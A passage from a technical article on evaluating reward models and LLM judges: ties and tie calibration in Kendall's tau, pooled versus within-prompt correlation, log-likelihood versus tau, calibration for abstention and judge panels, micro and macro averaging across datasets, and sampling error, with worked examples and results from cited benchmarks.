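None of these versions of tau gives a model credit for tying two answers that people also consider equal. Deutsch and colleagues propose an accuracy measure that does. It counts a pair as correct if the model and the labels rank the two answers in the same order or both tie them.

Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it misorders one of the 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it separates six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, but accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second.

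This measure disadvantages models that almost never give two answers the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two answers as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold. They try the score differences that occur in the data as thresholds and keep the one with the highest accuracy. With tie calibration, Metric-X ranks first on the English–German data at 60.5%, and GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks sixth at 57.3%.

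These percentages span a narrow range. A metric that ties every pair gets 53.4%, because people gave equal scores to that share of the pairs. Any metric can reach that level with a large enough tie threshold, so 53.4% is a more useful baseline than zero.

Tie calibration also chooses the threshold on the test data. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as a way to compare metrics fairly, but a threshold from one dataset may not suit another. For the metric BLEURT-20, thresholds from 2021 and 2022 gave similar results on English–German translations. The thresholds did not transfer between years on Chinese–English, possibly because the share of tied labels had risen from 23% to 41%.

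A single threshold can also produce ties that are not transitive. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a threshold of 1.5, the first answer ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first and third do not tie.

Tie calibration matters for reward models only when the labels contain ties. In OffsetBias, every pair has a sound answer and a flawed one, so a tie is never correct and the best threshold is zero. The procedure would be more useful for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 can give several answers the same score, and for mathematics problems with several correct solutions.

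### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

A rank correlation also depends on which answers researchers rank together. They can rank the answers to each prompt separately and average the results, as Lee and colleagues do, or pool all the answers into one list. Pooling makes little sense for a scalar reward model trained on preferences, because its scores are comparable only within a prompt. Pooling is more natural for a judge with a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, but it can make the judge look more useful than it is.

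Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives the first two 0.8 and 0.9, and the last two 0.2 and 0.3. The ordinary correlation across all four answers is 0.95, because the judge correctly scores the easy prompt's answers above the hard prompt's. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, because the judge scores the worse answer higher.

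Landesberg measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The main test used four answers to each prompt. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them with different background instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, which only approximate true quality.

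The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's average from the scores lowered the correlation to 0.27. The average tau-b within prompts was 0.26. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had good answers.

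Landesberg then simulated best-of-4, breaking ties for the top score at random. The judge captured 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%) of the possible gain, which is the difference in average quality between always choosing the best answer and choosing at random. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice if each prompt has a single best answer.

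Ties were a major reason for the weak result. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Among pairs that neither the judge nor the reference scored as tied, the judge was right 67.6% of the time. Counting the judge's ties as half right reduces this to 55.2%.

Another test compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
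|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The pooled correlation ranked the judges in the same order as their share of the gain, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to show which measure is better for choosing between judges. The pooled figure can still mislead a developer who wants to know whether a particular judge is good enough.

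In a further test, Landesberg adjusted the judges' scores to match the reference more closely, using a curve that never decreases. Such a curve cannot reverse the order of two answers, so it has almost no effect on which answer to a prompt comes first. The adjustment raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Both the correlation and the measured gain also depend on which answers are compared. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four answers. A test for best-of-n should therefore use answers as similar in quality as those the judge will have to choose between.

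The gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation was smaller on 512 mathematics problems with 32 solutions each, where each reference label is only correct or incorrect. Differences between prompts made up just 30% of the variance in these labels. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, but the judge still captured only about 30% of the possible gain.

Asking a judge to compare two answers directly can reduce ties, but it doesn't always lead to better choices. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison lowered GPT-5's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised its share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the results for both methods. In smaller tests of best-of-4, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on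 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40 prompts.

### Ranking whole models

Some developers use a judge to compare language models rather than individual answers. They average the judge's verdicts for each model over many prompts, then compare the ranking with one based on human votes. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in these averages, so a judge can rank models well even if it is unreliable on a single prompt.

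*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared this approach with measuring agreement on individual pairs. It tested Qwen2.5 judges of six sizes, using the same prompt and 6,500 verdicts per judge for each measure. For the ranking measure, it calculated the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of 26 language models and the Chatbot Arena ranking.

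The judge with 32 billion parameters had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and the one with 72 billion had 0.88, but the standard deviations, 0.052 and 0.074, were too large to show which was better. The judges agreed with people on 48% and 50% of individual pairs, respectively. The standard deviation of these figures was only 0.6 percentage points, small enough to show that the larger judge was better. Agreement of 50% is not chance level here, because a tie was a third possible verdict.

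Salinas and colleagues used agreement on individual pairs to search for better judge designs, because the ranking of whole models depends on 26 averages, while agreement uses each of the 6,500 comparisons directly.

### Two judge benchmarks from 2026

Recent benchmarks mostly rank answers within a prompt, but they differ in the measure they emphasise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on research reports, stories and other texts that average more than 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They used accuracy as the main measure and also reported Spearman correlation and tau-b. For preferences, they counted a tied verdict as correct only if the label was also a tie. They counted failed outputs as wrong, for example when the text was too long for the judge.

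Which judge is best depends on the measure. Qwen3-Max with reference material has the highest accuracy, at 67.4%. Qwen3-32B, with a list of scoring criteria and thinking mode off, has the highest Spearman correlation (0.565) and tau-b (0.467). Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can be good at ranking answers without being the best at deciding between pairs.

The averages cover different datasets because three of the six have no rank correlations, but this does not explain the disagreement. On the datasets that have both measures, Qwen3-Max still leads on accuracy (67.5% to 57.7%) and trails on tau-b (0.447 to 0.467).

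Ties and failed outputs are a more likely explanation. In one dataset, judges rank four surveys of the same scientific topic by their structure. Qwen3-Max has an accuracy of 82.1% and a tau-b of 0.641, almost the same as the 0.642 expected without ties. Qwen3-32B has an accuracy of 60.2% and a tau-b of 0.669, far above the 0.204 expected without ties. Accuracy counts Qwen3-32B's ties and failures as wrong, while tau-b penalises ties less and cannot use missing scores.

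*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) uses tau-b as its main measure of ranking. It tests whether judges can tell how well answers follow detailed instructions. The benchmark has 842 instructions with about seven answers each, and people checked every answer against a list of requirements. One answer ranks above another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. This leaves about 11 labelled preferences per instruction, roughly half of the possible pairs.

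With the list of requirements, the best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, reached a tau-b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. Without the list, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513. The specially trained reward models were tested only without the list, and none scored above 0.133, so it is fairer to compare them with Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513 than with Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609.

Wen and colleagues argue that benchmarks should test how well a judge ranks several answers, not only whether it picks the best one, because reinforcement learning often compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Their tau-b results also tracked best-of-8 performance more closely than the results of older benchmarks did. But a developer who plans to use best-of-n also needs to know how often the judge's first choice is right.

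## When the two measures disagree

Log-likelihood depends on the sign and size of every score gap, while Kendall's tau depends only on the signs. The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently.

### Three models on ten pairs

Suppose three reward models score the same ten held-out pairs. Model A orders nine pairs correctly and one wrongly, and the two scores in each pair differ by 1. Model B is model A with every score multiplied by five. Model C orders eight pairs correctly, with a score difference of 2 in each, and two wrongly, with a difference of 0.5 in each. The table gives each model's mean loss (the negative log-likelihood) before and after temperature scaling.

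| Model | Correct pairs | Kendall's tau | Mean loss | Mean loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.413 | 0.325 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.325 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.296 | 0.266 |

Tau puts A and B ahead of C, but the loss puts C first.

A and B differ only in scale, so both are right 90% of the time. A is underconfident because it gives its preferred answer a probability of 73%, and B is overconfident because it gives the same answer 99.3%. Temperature scaling turns both into the same model, with reward gaps of 2.197 and a confidence of 90%.

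C stays ahead after rescaling because its score gaps tend to be larger on the pairs it orders correctly. Before rescaling, its confidence is 88% on those pairs and 62% on the pairs it gets wrong. A is equally confident about every pair, so its scores don't indicate where it is wrong. B trails C by 0.210 before rescaling and by 0.059 afterwards, so about 72% of the difference comes from scale, and the rest comes from C's lower confidence on doubtful pairs.

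*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) calls these two parts of the loss calibration error and refinement error. It proves that, for a simple model in which the data follow Gaussian distributions, refinement error equals the loss that remains after temperature scaling. In that model, refinement error also falls whenever the error rate falls, so a fitted temperature would remove every disagreement between loss and accuracy. Models A and C show that this doesn't hold in general.

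During training, the total loss and the refinement error can be lowest at different times. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest held-out loss may therefore discard a later version that would have been better after rescaling.

### How often real models disagree

The two measures never disagree in Lee and colleagues' 15 comparisons between two methods on the same test set. One likely reason is that the scoring models in all three methods were trained with the same Plackett-Luce loss, on the same data, for a single pass. This made large differences in the scale of their scores less likely than between models from different developers.

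The results also show that these models resemble C more than A. If all of a model's gaps were the same size, its accuracy would determine the best log-likelihood it could reach at any temperature. The table compares this limit with the log-likelihoods Lee and colleagues report for the three test sets with two answers per prompt. The accuracies follow from the reported values of tau.

| Test set | Method | Accuracy | Limit with equal gaps | Reported log-likelihood |
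|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | ScalarRM | 80.0% | −0.500 | −0.436 |
| | MultitaskRM | 85.3% | −0.417 | −0.379 |
| | LatentRM | 85.6% | −0.412 | −0.373 |
| WildGuard | ScalarRM | 96.5% | −0.153 | −0.109 |
| | MultitaskRM | 93.8% | −0.234 | −0.142 |
| | LatentRM | 92.5% | −0.266 | −0.199 |
| OffsetBias | ScalarRM | 90.4% | −0.317 | −0.221 |
| | MultitaskRM | 93.3% | −0.246 | −0.153 |
| | LatentRM | 94.4% | −0.217 | −0.149 |

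All nine log-likelihoods are better than the limit, so the models must have given larger gaps, on the whole, to the pairs they were more likely to order correctly.

Even when both measures put the methods in the same order, the relative sizes of the gaps between methods can differ. On WildGuard, MultitaskRM orders about 13 fewer pairs correctly than ScalarRM, and its total log-likelihood over the 480 pairs is about 16 lower. LatentRM orders about six fewer pairs correctly than MultitaskRM, yet its total is another 27 lower. Either LatentRM makes more confident errors there, or it is less confident when it is right, and fitting a temperature would help show which.

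The two measures disagree more often when models are nearly equal in quality. Lin and colleagues averaged three training runs for each of 20 configurations, each combining a training objective with a kind of label. They fitted a separate temperature for every model on 11,026 pairs and tested it on 11,535 others, so differences in overall scale had little effect. Accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 73.8%, and mean loss from 0.511 to 0.534.

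These 20 configurations form 190 pairs. The two measures agree on which configuration is better in 167 pairs and disagree in 19, and the accuracies are equal in the other four. In one disagreement, a configuration with an accuracy of 73.60% has a loss of 0.517, while one with an accuracy of 73.52% has a loss of 0.515.

The overall agreement rate overstates how well the measures agree, because three of the objectives beat the other two on both measures regardless of the labels. Those comparisons account for 96 of the agreements. The measures agree on 71 of the remaining 94 comparisons. In every disagreement, the accuracies differ by at most 0.25 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

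### Training on one measure and testing on the other

The hybrids MultitaskRM and LatentRM differ mainly in how they reward the model that writes the reasoning trace. MultitaskRM uses Kendall's tau, while LatentRM uses the scoring model's log-likelihood. LatentRM scores better on both measures, including the one MultitaskRM uses as its reward, with a micro-average tau of 0.712 against 0.706. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewarding the trace for tau does not produce the best tau in the final scores.

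Part of the explanation may be that training and testing measure slightly different things. MultitaskRM's reward is based on the written scores, while the test applies tau to the scoring model's numbers. LatentRM does not train the writing model to get the written scores right. When the written scores were in the wrong order, LatentRM's scoring model recovered the correct order much more often than MultitaskRM's did.

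Tau is also a coarse reward. Both methods sample eight traces for each prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards. If a prompt has two answers and all eight traces order them correctly, every trace gets a tau of 1, so none is above average and the writing model learns nothing from that prompt. Log-likelihood would still give a higher reward to a trace that leads to a probability of 90% for the label (−0.105) than to one that leads to 60% (−0.511).

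The evidence that LatentRM's reward is better is weak. Each method had only one training run, and LatentRM did worse on both measures on WildGuard. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because LatentRM concentrated on general and mathematical questions, which made up 70% of the training data. The methods also differed in more than their reward, because MultitaskRM's training included a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model and LatentRM's published algorithm does not.

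LatentRM's accuracy was again slightly higher on pairs from two outside benchmarks. It scored 82.8% against 81.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell subtle errors from differences in style, and 72.1% against 71.9% on PPE Correctness, which uses problems with checkable answers. The results suggest that training for log-likelihood need not worsen the ordering, but they don't establish that it improves the ordering.

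### Choosing an answer and abstaining

Some uses, such as best-of-n, need only the order of the answers. For these uses, A and B are equally good, and both are better than C.

The choice changes if the system can pass doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a person reviews the two pairs with the smallest gaps out of every ten. With model C, the review catches both errors, which raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. Model A's gaps are all the same size, so the choice of pairs to review is effectively random. An average of 0.8 errors remain, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

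*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about language models in general. Two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. An AI agent, for example, may use its confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports for recent models from nine families and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration.

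Abstaining on a fixed share of cases requires only a ranking of the cases by confidence, not accurate probabilities. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* notes that temperature scaling leaves this ranking unchanged when there are two options. Kendall's tau can't measure how good the ranking is, because it compares answers to the same prompt rather than confidence across prompts.

AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, is a suitable rank measure. It is 0.5 for A and B, the same as for random confidence, and 1 for C. AUROC still can't detect confidence that is too high in every case.

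That matters when a system must keep its error rate below a fixed limit. If it accepts a verdict only when the stated probability is at least 95%, it accepts all ten of B's verdicts, including the wrong one, and none of A's. It must either correct the probabilities first or choose a cutoff using separate labelled data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says the same applies to routing, in which a system sends difficult requests to a different model.

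### Combining several judges

Probabilities are also useful for combining judges, because a reliable judge's vote should count for more. If judges err independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.197 and one with 70% gets 0.847, so the stronger judge outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three. A judge with 30% accuracy gets −0.847, which reverses its votes and makes it as useful as one with 70%.

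A weak judge can improve a panel's log-likelihood without improving its accuracy. Suppose a panel has one judge with 90% accuracy and one with 70%. The stronger judge always decides the verdict, so the panel's accuracy stays at 90%. But the verdict is right 95.5% of the time when the judges agree and 79.4% when they disagree. Using these probabilities gives the panel a mean log loss of 0.295, compared with 0.325 for the stronger judge alone.

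*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested whether developers should keep weak judges or use only the most accurate ones. It weighted each judge's votes by that judge's accuracy on labelled pairs, using a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty in the estimate. The table shows results on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, before any further calibration.

| Panel | Accuracy | Mean loss |
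|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 38 judges | 70.4% | 0.568 |
| Weighted vote of all 38 judges | 73.9% | 1.224 |
| Weighted vote of the five most accurate | 79.3% | 0.589 |

With all 38 judges, weighting improves accuracy but more than doubles the loss, taking it well above the 0.693 for guessing. The formula treats the judges as independent, although many are related models that make the same mistakes, so it counts the same evidence repeatedly and becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling lowers the weighted vote's loss to 0.545, slightly better than the majority vote, so most of the disagreement between accuracy and loss came from the scale of the scores.

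Li then calibrated each panel's probabilities with a three-parameter curve, fitted on half of the pairs and tested on the other half. On RewardBench 2, the five most accurate judges had a lower mean loss than the full panel of 174 before calibration (0.679 against 1.454), but a higher one afterwards (0.013 against 0.006). Li concludes that developers with labelled data should calibrate the full panel and not drop judges just because their accuracy is low.

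The calibrated figures look too good to be a fair test of that advice. In a comparison of calibration methods on RewardBench 2, the same curve raised held-out accuracy from 84.2% to 100%, although its only input was the panel's combined probability. The data probably recorded the correct answer under the same code every time, so the curve learned to predict that code regardless of the judges' outputs. Temperature scaling can't learn this shortcut, because it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. With temperature scaling, the full panels' losses on the four benchmarks ranged from about 0.23 to 0.55.

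Li's theoretical argument does not depend on these figures. An ideal predictor that knows how reliable every combination of votes is can ignore a useless judge, so an extra judge never worsens its expected log-likelihood or accuracy. When dropping judges improves a real panel, as on JudgeBench, the panel was combining the votes poorly. The theory therefore supports keeping weak judges only if there is enough labelled data to learn how to use them.

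### Soft labels

A model's probabilities can also serve as soft labels for training another model, which then inherits any errors in their scale. On the pair that A and B order wrongly, A gives the worse answer a probability of 73%, while B gives it 99.3%. C's two wrong labels each give the worse answer a probability of only 62%.

Some developers take soft labels from several sources. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on one of its language models, describes a reward model whose second stage of training used about 350,000 high-quality examples. Some labels reflected how strongly people preferred an answer, and others came from groups of models. Pairs with especially reliable labels had a fixed probability of 0.999, or 0.5 if the two answers were tied.

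Soft labels can also prevent a model from becoming overconfident about rare comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The training data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first answer has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between their scores without limit.

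The model then orders the pair correctly, so its accuracy on that pair is as high as possible. But it treats the preference as certain when 27% of people would disagree, so its held-out log-likelihood can become arbitrarily bad. If the third answer wins the single comparison instead, the model also gets the order wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this example to explain why a reward model's held-out loss can worsen after the first pass through the training data.

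Their remedy is to move the labels towards the model's current probabilities after each training pass. Answers that appear in many comparisons still end up with accurate probabilities, while a single comparison has little influence on the final scores.

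## Averaging over datasets: micro and macro

Researchers who test a reward model on several datasets usually combine the results into one number. The micro average weights every test item equally, and the macro average weights every dataset equally.

### Two averages of the same results

ScalarRM's averages follow from its five dataset means and the number of items in each set. For log-likelihood:

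micro = (1,680 × (−1.986) + 1,679 × (−1.154) + 480 × (−0.436 − 0.109 − 0.221)) / 4,799 = −1.176

macro = (−1.986 − 1.154 − 0.436 − 0.109 − 0.221) / 5 = −0.781

Lee and colleagues report −1.175 and −0.781. The small difference from the calculated values comes from rounding in the dataset means. The same calculation for Kendall's tau gives their figures of 0.673 and 0.718.

The micro average gives the two large datasets 70% of the weight, while the macro average gives them 40%. This affects ScalarRM's average log-likelihood because its mean is −1.570 on the items in the large sets and −0.255 on those in the three small ones. The difference in tau is smaller, with 0.628 on the large sets and 0.779 on the small ones.

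| Test set | Share of items | Share of total loss, micro | Share of total loss, macro | Share of total tau, micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 35% | 59% | 51% | 34% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 35% | 34% | 30% | 32% |
| HelpSteer3 | 10% | 4% | 11% | 9% |
| WildGuard | 10% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| OffsetBias | 10% | 2% | 6% | 12% |

The two large sets contain 70% of the items but account for 93% of the total loss, because longer rankings have lower likelihoods. They account for only 65% of the total tau, which has a fixed range. Macro averaging only partly corrects the imbalance in the loss, since the same two sets still account for 80% of the macro-averaged loss.

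Neither set of weights comes from data on how people use reward models. Lee and colleagues drew 28,000 items from each of the two large sources and 8,000 from each of the others, and these counts set the micro weights. The training data have the same proportions, so the micro average measures how well the model meets its training objective on new items. The macro average suits a developer who cares equally about all five domains.

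### Putting rankings of different lengths on one scale

One remedy is to divide each item's log-likelihood by the number of choices in the Plackett-Luce formula, which is three when there are four answers. Another is to compare the log-likelihood with the guessing level. The table shows these remedies applied to ScalarRM, assuming the UltraFeedback labels contain no ties.

| Test set | Log-likelihood | Per choice | Gain over guessing | Loss as a share of the guessing loss |
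|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | −1.986 | −0.662 | 1.192 | 62% |
| HelpSteer3 | −0.436 | −0.436 | 0.257 | 63% |
| WildGuard | −0.109 | −0.109 | 0.584 | 16% |
| OffsetBias | −0.221 | −0.221 | 0.472 | 32% |

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of choices helps, but picking the best of four answers is still harder than picking the better of two. Random guessing gets −1.059 per choice on a strict ranking of four answers, compared with −0.693 on a pair.

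Subtracting the guessing level makes a single result easier to read but can't change a comparison between models, because it shifts every model's result by the same amount. Dividing by the guessing level does change the comparison. After this division, ScalarRM does about equally well on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, although its raw log-likelihoods on the two datasets differ more than fourfold.

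Ties complicate both calculations. If every UltraFeedback label tied two of the four answers, the guessing level would be −2.485 instead of −3.178, and ScalarRM's loss would rise from 62% to 80% of the guessing loss. For mathematics, the level also depends on how many solutions each problem has and how many are right. If a prompt has only two answers and they are tied, its guessing level is zero, so its loss can't be divided by its guessing loss. Dividing each dataset's mean loss by its mean guessing loss avoids this problem.

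This last remedy would probably reverse the macro result between LatentRM and MultitaskRM. When divided by 0.693, LatentRM's deficit of 0.057 on WildGuard becomes 0.082, and its leads on HelpSteer3 and OffsetBias become 0.009 and 0.006. Its rescaled leads on the two large sets depend on the ties, but those leads can't exceed 0.009 and 0.053 if ScalarRM does better than guessing on both sets. LatentRM's four leads would then add up to less than its deficit on WildGuard.

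In one analysis in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) rescaled each category's results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models before combining categories. This rescaling needs no guessing level, but adding or removing a model changes the other models' results. Reporting every dataset separately, as Lee and colleagues do alongside their averages, lets readers apply their own weights.

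### When the weights decide the winner

A model that is better on every dataset has the better average under any weights. The weights can change the ranking of two models only when each is ahead on some datasets, as with LatentRM and MultitaskRM.

| Test set | LatentRM's lead in log-likelihood | LatentRM's lead in tau |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 0.061 | 0.008 |
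| HelpSteer3 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| WildGuard | −0.057 | −0.025 |
| OffsetBias | 0.004 | 0.021 |

LatentRM has a net lead of 0.022 over MultitaskRM in micro-average log-likelihood, and about 93% of it comes from the mathematics set. In the macro average, doubling WildGuard's weight from 10% to 20% cancels most of this lead, reducing it to 0.006. Without the mathematics set, MultitaskRM would have the better macro average.

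Suppose a developer gives WildGuard a weight of w and divides the rest equally among the other four sets. LatentRM leads MultitaskRM by an average of 0.02225 on those four and trails it by 0.057 on WildGuard, so the two models tie when (1 − w) × 0.02225 = w × 0.057, which gives w of about 28%. MultitaskRM scores highest when the weight on WildGuard is larger than that, and ScalarRM scores highest when it is much larger.

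| Measure | LatentRM is best | MultitaskRM is best | ScalarRM is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Below 28% | 28% to 77% | Above 77% |
| Kendall's tau | Below 30% | 30% to 53% | Above 53% |

A developer who mainly needs a reward model for safety could reasonably choose a weight above 30%, and would then prefer MultitaskRM on both measures. The case for a reasoning trace over plain ScalarRM depends much less on the weights.

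### Sampling error

A different sample of test items would have given slightly different averages. For n prompts with two answers each and no tied scores, the standard error of tau is √((1 − tau²) / n). LatentRM's tau of 0.850 on WildGuard's 480 pairs has a standard error of 0.024, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.90. MultitaskRM's tau of 0.875 is well inside that interval.

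The standard error of LatentRM's macro-average tau is about 0.01. Most of this comes from the three small sets, which have 60% of the weight but only 30% of the items. The standard error of the micro average is at most 0.01. LatentRM's leads over MultitaskRM, 0.003 and 0.006, are smaller than 0.01, but its leads over ScalarRM are about 0.04. These standard errors don't include the variation between training runs. The standard error of a log-likelihood can't be estimated from averages alone, because a few confident mistakes can account for much of the variation.

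Comparing separate confidence intervals is too cautious when two models are tested on the same items, since both tend to fail on the hard ones. A paired analysis uses only the items where the models differ, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) with explaining why this is more powerful. On WildGuard, MultitaskRM orders six more pairs correctly than LatentRM does. If the models disagree only on those six pairs, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.03. If they disagree on eight, with MultitaskRM right on seven and LatentRM on one, the p-value is 0.07. So the difference is significant at the 5% level only if LatentRM is never right where MultitaskRM is wrong.

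Randomness in a model's output adds further noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions, an accuracy of 50% and a standard error of 4 percentage points. With pairing alone, the smallest detectable difference between typical models is about 8 points. Also averaging each model's results over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. The same approach could help with LatentRM and MultitaskRM, whose scores depend on a sampled reasoning trace.

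Typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports 95% intervals of about ±3 percentage points for each model and domain, with 767 to 1,074 questions per domain. Intervals that wide can't separate models a point or two apart, although the paper calls the resulting rankings robust.

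Picking the top model from a long list adds a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking all the models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models share the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score, and place 13 of the 173 models in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the test. They found more than one model in the leading group on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

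### Pooling all the pairs

A third scheme pools the answer pairs from all prompts and computes one accuracy or tau over them. A prompt with eight answers has 28 pairs, so it counts 28 times as much as a prompt with two.

Suppose a model orders 14 of the 28 pairs correctly on one prompt and the only pair on another. Its tau is 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Pooling the pairs gives 15 correct and 14 wrong, for a tau of 0.03.

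On Lee and colleagues' test, UltraFeedback alone would contribute 10,080 pairs if its labels had no ties, and the three small sets together would contribute 1,440. The small sets hold 30% of the items but would have at most 11% of the pairs, even if every mathematics problem had only two solutions.

Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. The 28 pairs from one prompt share eight answers, so one badly misjudged answer can produce seven wrong pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* has a similar problem with several paraphrases of the same question, and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs would likewise account for the shared answers.

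### How reward-model benchmarks combine their results

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, averages scores in several ways (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). Its sections for chat, difficult chat and safety weight every prompt equally. The reasoning section gives mathematics and code equal weight, although it has 447 mathematics prompts and 984 coding prompts. A fifth section, Prior Sets, takes the unweighted mean of the scores on four older datasets, which have between 221 and 9,000 prompts each. The final score is a weighted mean of the five section scores. Prior Sets has half the weight of each other section because its labels are noisy and its tasks are poorly defined.

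These rules weight prompts very unequally. Prior Sets has 85% of the prompts but 11% of the final weight. A prompt from the chat section counts about 200 times as much as one from the summaries dataset, the largest in Prior Sets. Leaving out Prior Sets would move stablelm-2-12b-chat from eighth to sixth among the 20 models that Lambert and colleagues list. Two of the 20 have no result for Prior Sets, and their final scores match the plain mean of the other four sections. Since most models do worse on Prior Sets than on the other sections, a missing result can raise a model's final score.

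For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues use a simpler average, the unweighted mean of the scores on six domains. The smallest domain, questions with several right answers, has 102 prompts, and the largest, detecting off-topic answers, has 495. The unweighted mean treats the domains as equally important, so each prompt in the smallest counts almost five times as much as one in the largest.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, uses both approaches. For human preferences, it pools 16,038 non-tied votes from Chatbot Arena, so each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its frequency in the sample. For correctness, it takes the plain mean of five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Each correctness prompt has 32 answers, from which Frick and colleagues draw five pairs of one right and one wrong answer.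 Using every right-wrong pair would have given a prompt with 16 right answers 256 pairs, and one with 4 right answers 112.

Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. Accuracy on PPE's coding test ranges from 31% to 74%, but on its science test only from 48% to 63%, so coding affects the ranking more. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks third of 16 on the mean of the five tests because it has the best coding result. Without the coding test, it would rank eleventh, and Claude 3.5 used as a judge would overtake Athene-RM-70B for first place.

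A developer may also care more about a reward model's weakest domain than its average, since a language model in training can exploit any weakness. Frick and colleagues found that a low quantile of the category results predicted success after training better than the mean did, though their comparison included only nine reward models. On Lee and colleagues' test, the lowest tau on any dataset is 0.662 for LatentRM, 0.655 for MultitaskRM and 0.600 for ScalarRM.

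### How far the rule changes a leaderboard

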